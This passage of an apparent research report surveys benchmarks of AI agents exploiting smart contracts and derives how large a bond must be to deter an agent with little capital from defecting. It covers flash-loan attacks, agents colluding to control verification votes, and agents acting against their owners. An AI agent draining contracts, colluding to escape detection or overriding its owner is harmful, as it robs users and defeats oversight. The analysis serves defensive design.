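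Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave each agent ten times as much, 1,000,000 ETH or BNB, in their benchmark SCONE-bench. It contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent had to finish with at least 0.1 ETH or BNB more than it started with. The researchers converted the gain to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack.

Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts for $550.1 million in simulated revenue. Some models may have learned about the older attacks from their training data. The three best models together exploited 19 of the contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, for at most $4.6 million.

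Agents with the same starting balance could earn very different amounts. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus emptied every pool that listed the vulnerable token. Xiao and colleagues concluded that revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held, which agrees with the *SoK* survey's findings on human attackers.

### EVMbench and later tests

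OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), the benchmark contains 117 vulnerabilities from 40 code audits. Agents attack contracts on a new, empty blockchain instead of a copy of a real one, so they can use a flash lender only if the designers have added one. The announcement does not say whether they did, or how much money an agent starts with. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 71.0% on the exploit tasks. The score reflects the share of the target funds an agent drained, so it does not measure dollar revenue.

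Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, cite another version of the EVMbench paper, with 120 vulnerabilities and a top score of 72.2%. They also ran a harder test on 22 attacks that happened after mid-February 2026. They copied each blockchain as it stood one block before the real attack, and agents had to prepare the tokens they needed and finish with a net profit. Five agents tried all 22 cases and none succeeded, although the best agent had recognised 65% of the flaws in a separate detection test. One common failure was that agents could not combine token approvals, flash loans and other steps into one profitable sequence.

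*EvoPoC* (2026) describes a similar attack that needed flash-loan capital. A model recognised the flaw in all five runs but never produced a working exploit. The agents had other difficulties in both tests, so the results don't show how many would have succeeded with enough starting capital.

In a newer test, some agents could handle such attacks. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, collected 541 incidents and used 200 to test exploits. They told each agent which function was faulty and, once an attack worked, asked it to "scale up capital to match the original incident". They measured profit by following token transfers and valuing the tokens at exchange prices. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million. Its average score was 43.7%, where 100% means matching the real attacker's profit in every case.

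The medium-difficulty cases typically needed flash loans. GPT-5.5 scored higher on them than on the easy cases (50.5% versus 39.8%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower (14.8% versus 26.3%). Arranging a loan may therefore be an obstacle for some models but not others. The paper doesn't state a starting balance, so it is unclear how much of the capital the agents had to borrow.

| Test | Size | Starting balance | Flash loans | Measure of success | Headline result |
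|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 36 incidents | 100,000 ETH or BNB, plus 20 million stablecoins | Not needed | Change in ETH or BNB after selling surplus tokens | $9.33 million; 63% of the VERITE incidents |
| SCONE-bench | 405 contracts | 1,000,000 ETH or BNB | Not mentioned | Gain in ETH or BNB at that day's exchange rate | $550.1 million; 207 contracts exploited |
| EVMbench | 117 vulnerabilities | Not stated | Not stated | Share of target funds drained | 71.0% |
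| Peng and colleagues | 22 incidents | Not stated | Part of some attacks | Any net profit | 0 of 110 attempts |
| CyberChainBench | 200 incidents in the exploit test | Not stated | Typical in medium-difficulty cases | Value of tokens gained, compared with the real attacker's profit | $57.4 million; average score 43.7% |

### When a starting balance can replace a flash loan

If an attack fits into one transaction, the attacker can borrow the money and pay only the loan fee. At Aave's 0.05%, the fee on a $10 million loan is $5,000. That is small next to a gain of $1 million, so a starting balance is a very good substitute for the loan in a test of such an attack. An attack that needed the same loan but gained only $4,000 would lose money after the fee, yet a test that ignores the cost of capital would count it as a success.

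A1's accounting works much like a flash loan with no fee. The agent has to restore every token balance to its starting level before anything counts as profit, just as a flash borrower has to repay the lender. But the agent doesn't have to write the loan into its attack, which was one of the steps the agents failed at in the test by Peng and colleagues.

Starting capital also fails as a substitute for a loan if no lender could have supplied that much. At the ETH price during the first bZx attack, the 1,000,000 ETH that SCONE-bench gives agents was worth $265 million, about five times Qureshi's estimate of what all flash lenders could supply that month. At the price on the day of the Beanstalk attack, it was worth $3.05 billion, more than the largest Aave flash loan that Saggers and colleagues found.

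For other attacks, the balance may be too small or in the wrong token. The Makina attacker borrowed 280 million USDC, but A1's agents have only 20 million stablecoins. They would have to buy the rest or borrow it against their ETH, and buying that much would push up the price. A flash borrower can get the required token directly from a lender.

These problems affect only the size of the loan. A starting balance is much more misleading when an attack requires capital over time. An agent with 1,000,000 ETH could easily fund two futures accounts and 20 minutes of token purchases, as Eisenberg did at Mango, but our agent with $10,000 could not, even with ordinary DeFi credit.

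A copied blockchain makes such an attack look safer as well as cheaper, because nobody trades against a false price while the agent waits unless the researchers simulate other traders. Even a single-transaction attack can look more profitable than it would be on the live blockchain, because no searcher can copy it and get its own copy executed first, as one did at Makina.

Few of the tested attacks seem to need capital for long. Huang and colleagues explain that nearly all their cases fit into one transaction, because they come from DeFiHackLabs, a public library that reproduces each attack in a single test. Their cases include no governance attacks or attacks that wait for a price oracle to update. SCONE-bench draws on the same library, so its cases are probably similar. A large starting balance is therefore a reasonable replacement for a flash loan in most of these cases, but the results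 shouldn't be applied to attacks like the one on Mango.

### What it costs to run the agent

When an agent can borrow the capital for an attack, its main expense may be running the AI model that searches for one. All 432 runs of A1 cost $335.38 in total and found attacks worth about 28,000 times as much. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 cost $2.39 per case, or $478 for all 200 cases, and its simulated profit was about 120,000 times the total cost.

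Neither ratio is a realistic return, because the researchers chose contracts they knew were vulnerable. A real attacker also pays to examine contracts with no flaw. Xiao and colleagues say this is why they couldn't calculate a profit from SCONE-bench, so they ran a second experiment on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities.

GPT-5 cost $3,476 to run on all the contracts, or $1.22 each. It found two new flaws worth $3,694, for a profit of $218, or 6%. The agents again started with far more money than they needed, and at least one of the two attacks required no capital beyond gas because it only withdrew money the contract already held. Timing mattered more than capital, since the other flaw was worth about $2,500 when the researchers ran the test in October 2025 but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the exchange pools held more money.

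Because searching costs money, an agent's wealth affects its chance of finding an attack. Unlike a collateral requirement, this cost does not limit how much the agent can take once it has found one. An agent with $10,000 could have paid for the whole search almost three times. One with $1,000 could have checked about 820 contracts, with a 51% chance of missing both flaws if it had picked them at random.

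Gervais and Zhou built a model of this search. Let *ρ* be the share of contracts with a flaw, *P* the chance of finishing before someone else exploits it, *S* the chance that the agent finds a working attack, *R* the average revenue and *C* the cost of analysing one contract. The expected profit per contract is then

*ρPSR* − *C*

By one estimate, if one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, attackers break even when an exploit is worth $6,000, while defenders need $60,000. In the scan by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5 found flaws worth an average of $1,847 each in only 0.07% of the contracts, but it still made a small profit because each run was cheap.

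The results for the most expensive model, OpenAI's o3-pro, are inconsistent. The paper's text describes it as profitable when 0.1% of contracts are vulnerable, even if the search starts 30 days after a flaw appears, while a figure caption gives 0.6%. The higher number is more plausible. After a delay of only seven days, the chance of finding an attack in time is 21%. With revenue capped at $20,000, as in the model, the expected revenue at 0.1% is at most

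0.001 × 0.21 × $20,000 = $4.20

per contract. The model's cost includes $3 for infrastructure, and an average o3-pro run cost $3.59, so each contract would cost about $6.59 or more.

The model leaves out the cost of borrowing, so it would overstate the profit on a $6,000 exploit that needed a $10 million loan at Aave's fee. The attacker pays that fee only after finding an exploit, but has to pay for the search even if it finds nothing.

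### Testing agents with and without borrowing

None of these five tests compares an agent's success with and without borrowing on the same contracts. Such an experiment would need to give the same agents at least three kinds of funding:

1. a large starting balance
2. gas money only, with flash lenders available
3. gas money only, with flash lending disabled.

If agents do worse with flash loans than with a large balance, the gap measures how much harder an attack is when the agent has to arrange a loan or can't borrow enough. The difference between the second and third conditions measures how much more an agent with little capital can take by using flash loans. A fourth group could start with $10,000 and no flash loans, to measure the value of having a small amount of capital.

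Researchers could disable flash loans from lending protocols in their copy of the blockchain. Flash swaps are harder to remove because they use the same pools as ordinary trades. Researchers would also have to stop agents from using the testing software to give themselves tokens, as A1 does by forbidding the software's special commands.

The experiment would need more runs than the A1 test, in which o3-pro succeeded in 54.2% of 72 runs. The 95% confidence interval was 43% to 65%, which is too wide to detect a modest effect of funding. If runs were independent, about 390 per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. At $3.59 each, those runs would cost about $1,400 per condition. Repeated runs on the same contract are not fully independent, so the experiment would also need many different contracts.

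To include attacks that take longer than one transaction, test designers would also have to simulate arbitrageurs, liquidators and voters who respond while the agent's money is at risk. That would be much harder than changing the starting balance, and the results would depend on how quickly the simulated traders reacted.

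## An upper limit on the gain of an agent that can borrow

The tests in the previous section measured how much particular agents took from particular contracts. Someone who sets a bond needs to know the most an agent could gain, including from attacks that nobody has found yet. That maximum often doesn't depend on the agent's wealth.

### Three limits on the gain

Three amounts limit what an attacker can gain. Reachable value, *R*, is the most that anyone could remove from the contracts and accounts the agent can act on. Exit liquidity, *E*, is the money the agent could get for those assets and keep. The third amount, *A*, is the most the agent could take with the money at its disposal, which is its own capital *K* plus the credit *C* it can get for as long as the attack lasts. An agent can't remove what isn't there, keep money that nobody will pay it, or carry out an attack it can't fund,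 so

gain ≤ min(*R*, *E*, *A*(*K* + *C*)) − costs

The costs include gas, loan fees, losses from moving a price and any collateral the agent abandons. The formula should subtract only costs that every version of the attack would incur, because subtracting others could put the limit below what a more efficient attacker would gain.

*A* can never exceed *R*, but it is harder to calculate because it depends on the method of attack. Anyone can add up the balances of a set of contracts without knowing how an attack on them would work. To allow for unknown attacks, a bond setter should therefore start with the smaller of *R* and *E*.

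Exit liquidity has a simple ceiling when the only buyer is an automated market maker. If a constant-product pool holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars, selling it *q* tokens returns

*yq*/(*x* + *q*)

dollars before fees, which is always less than *y*. The attacker may also be able to sell on other exchanges or borrow against the tokens, and those sums count towards *E* too.

If the attack fits into one transaction, *C* is the amount flash lenders have available, and the third limit rarely matters. If the agent has to hold a position for longer, its credit is usually a multiple of its own capital, so the third limit can be the lowest again.

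The four main cases fit this pattern. In the best version of the first bZx attack that Qin and colleagues found, the attacker would have used everything bZx had to lend but less than half of the flash loan, so reachable value was the limit. Eisenberg also took everything Mango had to lend, but an attacker with less than about $4.6 million in the two futures accounts would have reached the third limit first. Exit liquidity was the limit at Beanstalk, because more than half of the victims' loss consisted of Beans that the attacker could not have exchanged for other assets. The attack on Makina stopped when the target pool ran out of USDC, so reachable value was the limit despite the very large loan.

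Reachable value must also include money the agent can make by betting on the damage. The fund in the Henderson case, for example, apparently profited at the expense of other traders. A limit based only on the target's own money would miss such gains.

### An agent with $10,000

Suppose the agent with $10,000 can reach tokens with a market value of $2 million. The only buyer is a pool that holds $6 million of the token and $6 million in stablecoins. Selling all the tokens would bring in

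$6 million × 2/(6 + 2) = $1.5 million

If a flash loan can fund the attack, the agent can gain up to $1.5 million, or 150 times its wealth of $10,000. It would gain much less from an attack that requires holding a leveraged position over time. At the leverage and price rise of the Mango attack, $10,000 would produce a paper profit of $245,000, and only if someone else paid to move the price.

A bond of ten times the agent's wealth would be $100,000. Even if the agent were certain to forfeit it, the agent would still net $1.4 million in the first case and $145,000 in the second.

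### How large a bond has to be

Let *G* be the agent's gain from defection, *B* the bond, and *d* the probability that someone detects the defection and the agent forfeits the bond. An honest agent gets its bond back.

An agent that has moved the money out of reach keeps its gain even if someone detects the defection. It then gains *G* for certain and loses *B* with probability *d*, so its expected profit is *G* − *dB*. Defection doesn't pay if

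*B* > *G*/*d*

With a gain of $1.5 million and a 50% chance of detection, the bond has to exceed $3 million.

If detection also leads to the recovery of the whole gain, the agent keeps *G* only when it escapes detection. Its expected profit is (1 − *d*)*G* − *dB*, and defection doesn't pay if

*B* > *G*(1 − *d*)/*d*

The bond now must exceed $1.5 million. The two results always differ by *G*, because taking back the gain has the same effect on a detected agent as adding *G* to its bond. If investigators recover only a share *r* of the gain, the bond must exceed *G*/*d* − *rG*, which is $2.25 million when they recover half.

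| Chance of detection | Minimum bond if the agent keeps the gain | Minimum bond if detection recovers the gain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | $15 million | $13.5 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| 90% | $1.67 million | $167,000 |
| 99% | $1.52 million | $15,000 |

The $100,000 bond would therefore be enough if detection always recovered the gain and the chance of detection was above 93.75%. If the agent keeps the gain even when detected, that bond is too small whatever the chance of detection. These formulas assume the agent cares only about its expected profit from a single defection. An agent that would also lose future income needs a smaller bond.

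Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, proposes similar deposits for supply chains, where a company would forfeit its stake if two of its signed claims contradicted each other. If *h* independent observers each have at least a probability *p* of noticing a contradiction, the chance that someone notices is at least

1 − (1 − *p*)ʰ

Ten observers who each have a 20% chance of detecting a contradiction would together detect 89% of contradictions. In the example, that would reduce the bond to $1.68 million if the agent keeps the gain, or about $180,000 if detection recovers it. Cochinescu's detection model agreed with measurements on a single machine, but Cochinescu didn't test it against adversaries who adapt to avoid detection.

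When *k* parties collude, Cochinescu divides the second formula by *k*, so 15 colluders would each need to post only $100,000 to cover a $1.5 million gain. This works if they share the gain equally and each faces the same chance of losing its stake. But if the group can arrange for one member to take all the blame, it risks only $100,000. With a 50% chance of detection, the group's expected profit would be $700,000, even if detection recovered the whole gain.

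### A stake based on the value of the job

*AgentCity* extends the first formula to a system that confiscates only part of the stake. If *f* is the share that a detected agent forfeits, the stake has to exceed *G*/(*df*). With an estimated detection rate of 80.5% and a forfeited share of 33%, an agent would have to lock up $376,259 before taking on a $100,000 job.

The detection rate comes from a model in which three agents perform the same task and at least two must agree on the result. Each honest agent has a 50% chance of spotting a manipulated result. Someone spots it 87.5% of the time if none of the three colludes and 75% of the time if one does. If two collude, they control the vote, and the chance of detection is zero. *AgentCity* averages these outcomes, assuming each agent independently has a 12% chance of colluding. If the honest agents all make the same mistakes, as copies of one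 AI model might, the average falls to 48% and the required stake rises to $631,145. The average doesn't apply to an owner who deliberately gets two agents into the same group of three.

The stake calculation assumes that a defecting agent can gain at most the value of the job, which is wrong if the job gives the agent access to contracts that it can attack with a flash loan. In the example, the agent would expect to lose $100,000 of its stake and gain $1.5 million. Even if the stake were tripled, as *AgentCity* recommends for a safety margin, the expected loss would be only $300,000. At the same detection and forfeiture rates, a stake based on the actual gain would be about $5.6 million.

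A bond can't deter defection that nobody can detect. *AgentCity* acknowledges this for some kinds of manipulation, and Cochinescu's system can't detect a company that lies consistently.

### Why a fine doesn't replace a bond

Having a court fine the agent after it defects, instead of requiring a bond in advance, fails when the agent has too little money, as Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 who becomes liable for $100,000 can pay only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives them no extra reason to be careful.

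Shavell's model is about accidents. A person takes care that costs them the equivalent of *x*, and an accident happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as they take more care. If an accident causes a loss of *L*, the best level of care minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

But a person who cares only about expected costs and has assets of *y*, less than *L*, will instead minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

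They take too little care, and if their assets are low enough, they take none.

In the example, an agent that has hidden its gain can pay only its original $10,000, so it expects to lose just $5,000 from a $3 million fine with a 50% chance of detection. Raising the fine to $300 million would make no difference. A $3 million bond avoids this problem, even though it looks only as effective as the fine, because the agent hands over the money before it gets the opportunity to defect.

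Shavell was wary of requiring people to own a minimum amount before they engage in a risky activity. A chemical plant could cause several million dollars of harm, but if accidents are rare, the expected harm might be only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some people who could pay for the expected harm and would run the plant safely.

This objection to bonds is weaker for agents that can choose to cause the maximum loss. The plant's expected harm is low because explosions are unlikely, whereas an agent can decide to carry out a profitable attack. A large bond will still exclude some agents that would never have defected, and nobody has a reliable way to identify them in advance.

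The bond also has to be held where the agent can't take it. The proposal that emptied Beanstalk's contract would have taken any bond held there too. The bond must stay locked until others have had time to detect a defection. Otherwise, the agent could use a flash loan to post a large bond only for the instant when a contract checks for one.

### The cost of corruption and the profit from it

Blockchain designers similarly consider a network secure against a rational attacker if the cost of corruption (what the attacker would have to pay or lose) exceeds the profit from corruption (what the attacker would gain). For a bonded agent that keeps its gain, the expected cost is *dB* and the profit is *G*.

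Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, applies this comparison to Bitcoin. Miners compete to add blocks by performing calculations, and someone with most of the computing power can rewrite recent transactions. The argument has three steps:

1. Miners join until their costs roughly equal their rewards, which Budish puts at about $250,000 per block.
2. An attacker has to match the honest miners' computing power, so an attack costs about the same per block.
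3. The network is secure only if this cost, over the length of the attack, exceeds what the attacker would gain.

An attack lasting six blocks, or about an hour, would therefore cost about $1.5 million. If an attacker stood to gain $1.5 billion, rewards would have to be a thousand times higher, and the network would have to pay them all the time, even if nobody attacked.

The attacker in this argument pays a flow, a cost that continues for as long as the attack lasts. Security is much cheaper if the attacker also loses the capital used in the attack, which Budish calls a stock. Budish estimates that this would raise the cost of an attack by three to four orders of magnitude.

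Borrowing can turn a stock cost back into a flow, because the agent pays a fee for capital instead of tying up its own. Buying enough deposits to control Beanstalk would have tied up at least $366 million in a protocol that was about to collapse, whereas the attacker's loan from Aave cost about $900,000. Borrowing also raises a poor agent's profit from corruption, since the agent can take much more than its own money would have allowed.

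A bond restores the stock cost as long as someone can confiscate the bond. Ethereum can confiscate the stakes of validators who attack it, but Budish reports that this works reliably only under strong assumptions about the network and if the attacker controls less than two thirds of the stake. A larger attacker could use its control to avoid the punishment.

Some services let validators use the same stake to secure several systems, a practice called restaking. If agents could reuse bonds this way, three services might each accept the same $3 million bond and each hold $1.5 million that the agent could take. An agent that attacked all three together and kept the money would gain $4.5 million. With a 50% chance of detection, the bond would have to exceed $9 million to deter the attack. In *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025), each attack uses up part of a validator's stake, but the validator's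 total loss can't exceed the whole stake.

That paper also considers an adversary who uses an outside budget to pay validators to attack. If someone pays an agent an amount *b* to defect and the agent keeps it, the bond has to exceed (*G* + *b*)/*d*. A competitor that paid the agent $500,000 would raise the required bond in the example from $3 million to $4 million. The payment could come from someone who had never used the contracts the agent attacked, so a search of those contracts wouldn't reveal it.

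Few people have applied these ideas to AI agents. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that agents have mostly used blockchains for payments and describes economic penalties for their behaviour as a promising research area.

### When a lender pays for the bond

An agent with $10,000 can't post a $3 million bond without outside money. If a lender provides the bond and the agent defects, the lender loses up to $3 million, while the agent may lose only its own $10,000.

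What matters for deterrence is how much the agent and whoever controls it would lose. If that amount is *a*, and the agent keeps its gain, defection doesn't pay only when

*a* > *G*/*d*

The size of the bond doesn't appear in this condition. If *a* is $10,000, the expected loss is $5,000, the same as with the fine the agent couldn't pay.

Shavell found a similar problem with compulsory liability insurance. If the insurer pays for all the harm and can't observe how careful its customers are, they have no reason to take care, and may take less than they would without insurance, when their own assets would be at risk. If the insurer can observe their care and adjust the premium to match, they take the right amount. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also concludes that compulsory insurance tends to reduce risk only if insurers can observe care.

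A borrowed bond is therefore more useful when the lender can monitor the agent. A lender with $3 million at stake has good reason to check which contracts the agent calls and to block dangerous transactions. To stop a flash loan attack, it has to do this before the transaction executes.

The lender can also require a guarantee from the agent's principal. Shavell argues that making a third party liable reduces risk to the extent that the third party has assets to lose and can control the person who might cause harm. A company with $5 million that can restrict its agent's transactions meets both conditions, but a company that owns only the agent's $10,000 has no other assets to lose.

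Charging interest doesn't by itself deter an agent that borrows its bond to carry out an attack. At 5% a year, borrowing a $3 million bond costs $150,000 a year, or $411 a day. An honest agent that needs the bond all year may not be able to afford that, but an agent that plans to take $1.5 million tomorrow can easily pay for one day. Unless the lender checks its customers, high interest rates may drive away the honest ones first.

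A loan between two accounts with the same owner doesn't weaken a bond, because the owner still loses the money if the agent forfeits the bond. Whoever sets the bond should therefore check who would bear that loss, regardless of which account paid the deposit.

Even then, the bond deters an attack only if the person who loses the money controls the agent's decisions. If an AI agent defects against its owner's wishes, the threat to the owner's money may not deter it. The bond still gives the owner a reason to supervise the agent, and it can compensate victims.

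### Can agents afford such large bonds?

Bonds based on the worst case would be far too expensive for many agents. One way to build up a bond is to hold back the agent's pay, much as *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* suggests holding rewards in escrow until someone has checked the work. But an agent that earned $1,000 a month and set it all aside would need 250 years to save $3 million.

*AgentCity* answers that honest agents get their stakes back, so their cost is only the interest they give up. On its $376,259 stake, that is about $52 a day at 5% annual interest. This helps agents whose owners already have the money, but others would have to borrow the stake, with all the problems of a borrowed bond.

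A better solution is to limit what the agent can take. Suppose the contracts let it withdraw no more than $50,000 before someone reviews its activity and can stop it. With a 50% chance of detection, a bond of just over $100,000 is enough even if the agent keeps what it takes. That is about ten times the agent's wealth, but the bond is adequate because of the withdrawal limit, regardless of how much the agent owns.

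An owner can't get around this rule by using more agents. Taking $1.5 million would require 30 of them, and their bonds would total more than $3 million. But the withdrawal limit has to cover every route out of the contracts, including loans and trades at false prices. It would also delay honest users who want to move large amounts.

### Rivals and legal penalties

An attacker may lose the profit to a rival, as the person who devised the Makina attack did. If the agent gets to keep the gain only in a share *s* of attempts, its expected gain is *sG*, and the first bond formula becomes

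*B* > *sG*/*d*

When rivals take the money half the time, the bond in the example falls from $3 million to $1.5 million. A bond setter shouldn't rely on this reduction, because an agent may be able to hide its transaction from rivals by sending it directly to a block builder. The victims lose the money whether the agent or a rival takes it.

The prospect of legal punishment can reduce the bond too. Budish compares a blockchain with a bank that relies entirely on its own guards. An ordinary bank can also call the police, so a robber risks prison. The same police and courts protect many banks, so their cost doesn't grow in proportion to the money at risk.

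Suppose the people behind an agent have a probability *q* of conviction and regard the punishment as equivalent to losing *P* dollars. Defection doesn't pay if

*dB* + *qP* > *G*

With a 10% chance of a punishment equivalent to $5 million, the bond in the example falls to $2 million. Shavell notes that the threat of prison can deter people who have too little money for a fine to matter. But *q* may be close to zero for an anonymous agent, and Eisenberg's case shows that conviction is uncertain even for a known attacker. A bond setter can therefore reasonably reduce the bond only for an agent whose operator is known and within reach of the courts.

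### Contracts that depend on other contracts

Reachable value can be hard to calculate because contracts rely on one another. At both Makina and Mango, the attacker distorted prices in some markets and took the money from somewhere else.

To find *R*, a bond setter can list every contract the agent may call, add every contract that those can call or whose payments depend on their prices, balances or votes, and repeat until there are no more to add. The total of their balances is an upper limit, but probably one that is much too high, since a single attack is unlikely to empty every contract. Tests with AI agents can show that at least a certain amount is reachable, but a failed test doesn't prove that the rest is safe.

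An attacker can also target the least secure service that an application depends on. According to EigenLayer, a restaking service, an application is no more expensive to corrupt than the cheapest service it depends on. For example, a lending protocol on a very secure blockchain may still use a price oracle that an attacker can corrupt for little money.

Reachable value can also increase overnight, through a new deposit or connection between contracts, while a bond set last month stays the same. Contracts could refuse new deposits or connections until the agent increases its bond. That would be impractical for contracts open to everyone, but it could work for an agent whose wallet can call only a short list of approved contracts. The wallet could suspend access to any contract whose reachable value had grown too large for the agent's bond.
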